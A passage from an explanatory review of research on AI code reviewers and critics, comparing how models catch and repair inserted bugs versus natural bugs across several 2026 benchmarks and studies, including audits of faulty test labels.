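Plain self-play is the clearest test of transfer in the table, because the only bugs in its training were inserted. It raised the number of natural bugs the model repaired from about 18 to about 27 out of 254. This small gain could be partly chance. With another starting model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, plain self-play also slightly raised performance on natural bugs, but slightly lowered it on bugs that annotators had inserted or edited.

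The table seems to conflict with the later decline, since plain self-play still beats the untrained model on bugs from every source. Choi and colleagues used separate validation tasks to choose which stage of training to test, so they may have picked a version from before most of the decline. Another table in the paper lists an average of 20.9% for plain self-play, with 31.7% on annotators' bugs, without an explanation for the difference. If that result is more typical, drift leaves the model worse than it was before training.

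Anchored Self-Play improved on plain self-play by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The gain was about 11 points on natural errors from Qwen and gpt-oss, and 3.4 points on the two sources that involved annotators. With Anchored Self-Play, the model repaired 54 of the 254 natural bugs, twice as many as with plain self-play.

That larger gain is not purely transfer from inserted bugs, because half of the 900 reference bugs were natural errors by the same two models that supplied the natural test bugs. But training on the reference bugs was not enough by itself, since the "repair only" version also trained on them and repaired only 29 natural bugs. Adding reference bugs to plain self-play raised the average score from 29.1% to 29.5%, adding only the similarity reward raised it to 30.9%, and adding both raised it to 36.1%. The reference bugs apparently helped most when the model also generated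 many more bugs like them.

Restricting the inserted bugs to simple rules gave worse results. Choi and colleagues tried self-play in which the model could only insert bugs by choosing from a set of automatic changes, similar to those used for mutants. After this training, the model repaired about 9 of the 254 natural bugs, half as many as before, but did slightly better on annotators' bugs. Anyone who tested it only on the annotators' bugs would have concluded that the training helped.

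Choi and colleagues also varied the source of the reference bugs. With only human bugs as references, the model scored 67.5% on annotators' bugs, the highest of any version, but repaired 29 of the natural bugs, barely more than the 27 with plain self-play. With only model errors as references, it repaired 39. It repaired the most natural bugs, 54, with the mixed set, even though only half of those references were natural. They suggest that a varied set covers more kinds of mistake, but they did not test whether variety itself caused the improvement.

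## The same reviewers tested on inserted and natural bugs

In several studies from 2026, researchers tested the same general-purpose models on both inserted and natural bugs, without first training them as critics on the inserted bugs. If such a model does worse on natural bugs, those bugs were harder for it to catch, and the gap is not a failure to transfer what it learned from training on inserted bugs.

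Because of this difference in difficulty, it is impossible to tell from a trained critic's final scores alone how much of the gap between inserted and natural bugs comes from training. If its catch rate after training is 30 points lower on natural bugs than on inserted ones, but was already 20 points lower before training, most of the gap comes from the difficulty of the bugs.

### Natural bugs and mutants in the same hardware designs

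*RTLReviewBench*, published in November 2026, offers the closest comparison. It tests reviewers on modules (self-contained parts of a digital circuit) written in the hardware language Verilog. A reviewer sees a specification and one module but cannot run a simulation. It must call the module correct or buggy and give a short reason.

Forty-two of the designs each have a correct module, a module with a natural bug and a mutant. The modules with natural bugs are failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder models to write the module from its specification. The mutants are copies of the correct module with one rule-based change, such as replacing `==` with `!=`. Zhu and Ranawat (2026) released both sets of bugs with *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*.

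Twelve models reviewed every module, giving 504 verdicts of each kind. They reviewed the correct modules twice, once for each half of the comparison. The counts below for correct modules are calculated from the published percentages.

| Modules | Wrong verdicts out of 504 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural bugs | 28 missed | 5.6% |
| Mutants | 9 missed | 1.8% |
| Correct modules, natural-bug half | 111 rejected | 22.0% |
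| Correct modules, mutant half | 104 rejected | 20.6% |

The reviewers missed natural bugs three times as often as mutants. They rejected slightly fewer correct modules in the mutant half, so they did not catch more mutants just by objecting more often. The correct code was the same both times, so the difference between 111 and 104 also roughly shows how much verdicts vary between runs.

Ten of the twelve models missed fewer mutants than natural bugs, but no single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two halves after a correction for testing twelve models. The pooled difference in missed bugs was highly significant (*p* < 0.001), but this overstates the certainty because the 504 verdicts on each kind of bug cover only 42 natural bugs and 42 mutants, and different models may well miss the same ones. Llama 3.3 70B alone accounted for 9 of the 28 missed natural bugs and 4 of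 the 9 missed mutants. Without it, the miss rates would be 4.1% for natural bugs and 1.1% for mutants.

The size of the gap also depends on the rules that made the mutants. In the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses were on mutants made by swapping the two possible results of a conditional expression. Reviewers missed 5.0% of these, nearly the rate for natural bugs, but missed none of the mutants made by swapping logical "and" with logical "or". A test set with more of the conditional-expression mutants might have shown hardly any gap.

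Six models caught every mutant on the 42 designs, so a test on these mutants could not show any further improvement in their catch rate. All six still missed between one and three natural bugs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro missing one.

### Faulty test cases and wrong reasons

An audit removed six of the benchmark's original 120 designs. Their supposedly buggy modules had no real logic fault and failed only because of how the simulator worked. In three, a delay written into the code made the output arrive too late for the test's very fast clock. The other three differed from the correct version only at the start of the simulation, for example because the correct version set an initial value that the specification did not require.

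Reviewers usually called these six modules correct, and the benchmark counted each of those verdicts as a missed bug. These verdicts made up 59 of the 118 apparent misses. All three modules with delays came from the same fine-tuned code generator, which made most reviewers seem to miss 30% to 50% of that generator's bugs. With those three modules removed, nine of the twelve models missed none of the generator's bugs. Two of the six removed modules also had mutants, so leaving them in would probably have exaggerated the gap between natural bugs and mutants.

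Zhu and Ranawat had run into a similar problem when they asked GPT-5.5 to repair 79 mutants. Adding the specification to the model's instructions seemed to lower its success rate by 11.4 percentage points. When they ignored the first clock cycle of each simulation, the specification raised the success rate by 7.6 points.

A model can also correctly call a module buggy for the wrong reason. *RTLReviewBench* describes an audit of all 1,309 cases in which a model correctly called one of the 114 remaining buggy modules buggy. Two language models judged the explanations, a third settled their disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models had labelled false. About 94% of the explanations identified the real fault. Among the rest, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but both gave a legal piece of Verilog as the reason and never mentioned the reset.

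The audit made the biggest difference for Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the buggy modules but gave the right reason for only 41%. The audit did not cover the mutants, so the comparison between 28 and 9 misses is based only on verdicts, not reasons. If reviewers gave wrong reasons more often for natural bugs than for mutants, the real gap is wider.

Some reviewers have high catch rates mainly because they reject code readily. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the buggy modules but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. When prompted to work through the code before giving its verdict, it missed 8.8% of the buggy modules and rejected 19.3% of the correct ones. A reviewer that rejects most code will catch most bugs of any kind, which can hide a difference in difficulty between inserted and natural bugs.

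### A much larger fall on real pull requests

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, reported a far larger gap. They tested five models on 100 mutants, made with 13 rules from eight short pieces of code, and on 50 pull requests that had fixed real bugs in well-known projects. They scored the reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate).

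F1 is high only if both precision and catch rate are high. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the mutants and 0.066 on the real pull requests. F1 fell even more for the other four models.

The two sets differed in more than the origin of the bugs. The median change was 5 lines for the mutants and 117 for the real pull requests, which also included formatting changes and edits to several files. Haiku's F1 was 0.657 on changes of fewer than 10 lines and at most 0.070 on changes of more than 50. But the longest mutant had 40 lines, and the published counts imply that only two of the real pull requests had 50 lines or fewer. With so little overlap in length, the study cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of real bugs. Length probably matters by itself, because Yang and colleagues found in CRBugBench, where all the bugs are natural, that reviewers did worse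 on larger and more varied pull requests.

The labels are a more serious problem. For the mutants, the program that inserted each bug also recorded its location. For the real pull requests, Kumar and colleagues automatically labeled each piece of code that the fix changed or removed as the location of a bug. A fix may also rename a variable or tidy up nearby code, and they acknowledge that some labels may describe such changes. If a reviewer ignored one of these, the scoring would wrongly count it as a missed bug.

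The published totals give a rough idea of the effect. If each mutant had one label, the real pull requests had four or five each, and Haiku made an average of two comments on them. Even if every comment had matched a different label, Haiku's F1 would have been only about 0.6. The paper also does not state whether the models reviewed the code before or after the fix. If they reviewed the fixed code, the bug was gone, and a reviewer that reported nothing would have been right.

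Kumar and colleagues also tested Haiku on 50 other real pull requests, for which people had listed 136 valid review comments. Its F1 was 0.364, more than five times the earlier 0.066, and it caught 41.2% of the listed problems. The projects and the judge also differed, so better labels may not explain the whole improvement. Still, 0.066 is a poor estimate of how well the model reviews real code.

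There are other reasons to be cautious about the paper's results. When Kumar and colleagues combined Haiku's comments with those of a second model, the reported catch rate fell from 29.3% to between 19.5% and 22.6%. This should be impossible, because extra comments cannot undo a catch Haiku already made. The work was also part of a project by VibeOps, which makes a code reviewer, and all the models used that product's prompt.

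### Explanations of planted bugs

A replication from November 2026 looked more closely at what reviewers write about inserted bugs. In the original study, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models on short Python and Java functions. One of the buggy functions should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

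```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

Claude Haiku traced `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and showed that the next call has the same arguments, so the function never finishes. It correctly proposed `gcd(b, a % b)` for the last line.

Farrag first checked the labels and found that the original study's code defined the tests for the MBPP problems but never ran them, so every MBPP function that loaded had passed, including 252 buggy ones. After the audit, 612 buggy functions and 424 supposedly correct ones remained.

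When Farrag asked for an explanation and a fix, the reviewer models accepted only 0.8% of the buggy functions. They were evidently not just guessing that something was wrong. Of the 3,643 reviews that correctly rejected a buggy function, 99.5% identified the planted change and 93.1% proposed a fix that passed the available tests.

Language models judged the explanations after seeing the correct function and the exact line that differed. In a control test, they recognised all 30 explanations that had been rewritten to blame an unchanged line, but no person checked their judgements of the real reviews. Farrag added the measure after the main results were in, and so describes this part of the study as exploratory.

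The 99.5% figure covers only planted bugs in short functions with written requirements. The functions come from public collections that are several years old, so the models may have seen correct versions in training. The figure also excludes reviews of correct code, where the same prompt led to false alarms on 16.0% of the functions that had passed the audit.

However, many of those alarms were justified. Further checks showed that 79 of the 424 "correct" functions failed on some valid input. Nobody had inserted these faults, so they are a small, accidental set of natural bugs. Many were in Java translations of Python solutions, where, for example, a large integer could overflow.

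Farrag did not report a catch rate for these functions, but the published counts allow an estimate. The reviewers proposed fixes in 406 rejections of "correct" functions. Of these rejections, 121 were of functions that still counted as correct after the checks, and the other 285 were of the 79 faulty ones. Six models reviewed each faulty function, making 474 reviews, so they rejected the faulty functions about 60% of the time, compared with more than 99% for functions with planted bugs.

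The true detection rate for natural bugs in this collection is probably below 60%. Farrag looked for faults mainly in functions that at least one reviewer had rejected, so most faulty functions that every reviewer accepted were still counted as correct. A rejection also does not prove that the reviewer found the fault, although at least one reviewer named the fault in 29 of the 39 faulty functions in one group.

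However, these natural bugs were unusually well hidden. The tests used in the audit had missed them but caught every planted bug. In 29 of the functions, the only fault appears at a numeric limit, which a reviewer might reasonably ignore. The estimate therefore shows that the 99.5% is a poor guide to performance on subtle natural bugs, but it does not measure the effect of planting a bug on purpose.

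### Which kind of bug is harder

The hardware reviewers found mutants more easily than natural bugs, but in OpenAI's test, people had more trouble finding CriticGPT's tampered bugs than the natural ones. Much of this difference comes from how each set was made. A mutation rule makes its change whether or not the result is obvious, whereas OpenAI's contractors chose their own changes and tried again if a critic found the bug too easily. The natural bugs also differed. A human rater had noticed each of OpenAI's, while simulation had exposed all of those in the hardware benchmark, including any that a reader might overlook.

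Human-inserted bugs are not necessarily hard to repair. For BugSourceBench, annotators inserted bugs by making small edits to working solutions, and they did not have to fool a critic. Without test results, GPT-5.2 repaired these bugs far more often than models' natural errors.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course who used GPT-4o-mini to write C programs. Students saw the model's program unchanged if it failed the tests, but if it passed, the system usually had the model insert a small bug first. When the first program a student saw had an inserted bug, the student's next step solved the problem 89.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% for a natural bug.

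Pădurean and colleagues warn that this does not show which kind of bug is inherently harder. The system inserted bugs only after the student had described the task well enough for the model to solve it, while many natural bugs came from unclear or mistaken instructions. Students who edited the code themselves typically changed 4 characters to deal with an inserted bug and 24 to deal with a natural one.

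Other model-made bugs are much harder for tests to detect. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined 65 programs that language models had altered and that had passed even an extended set of tests. Nine behaved exactly like the original, but 49 had serious bugs in unusual cases.

Comparing a critic's scores on simple mutants and natural bugs can therefore make transfer look worse than it is. Transfer can also look better than it is if the comparison is between tampered bugs and natural bugs that a rater had already noticed.
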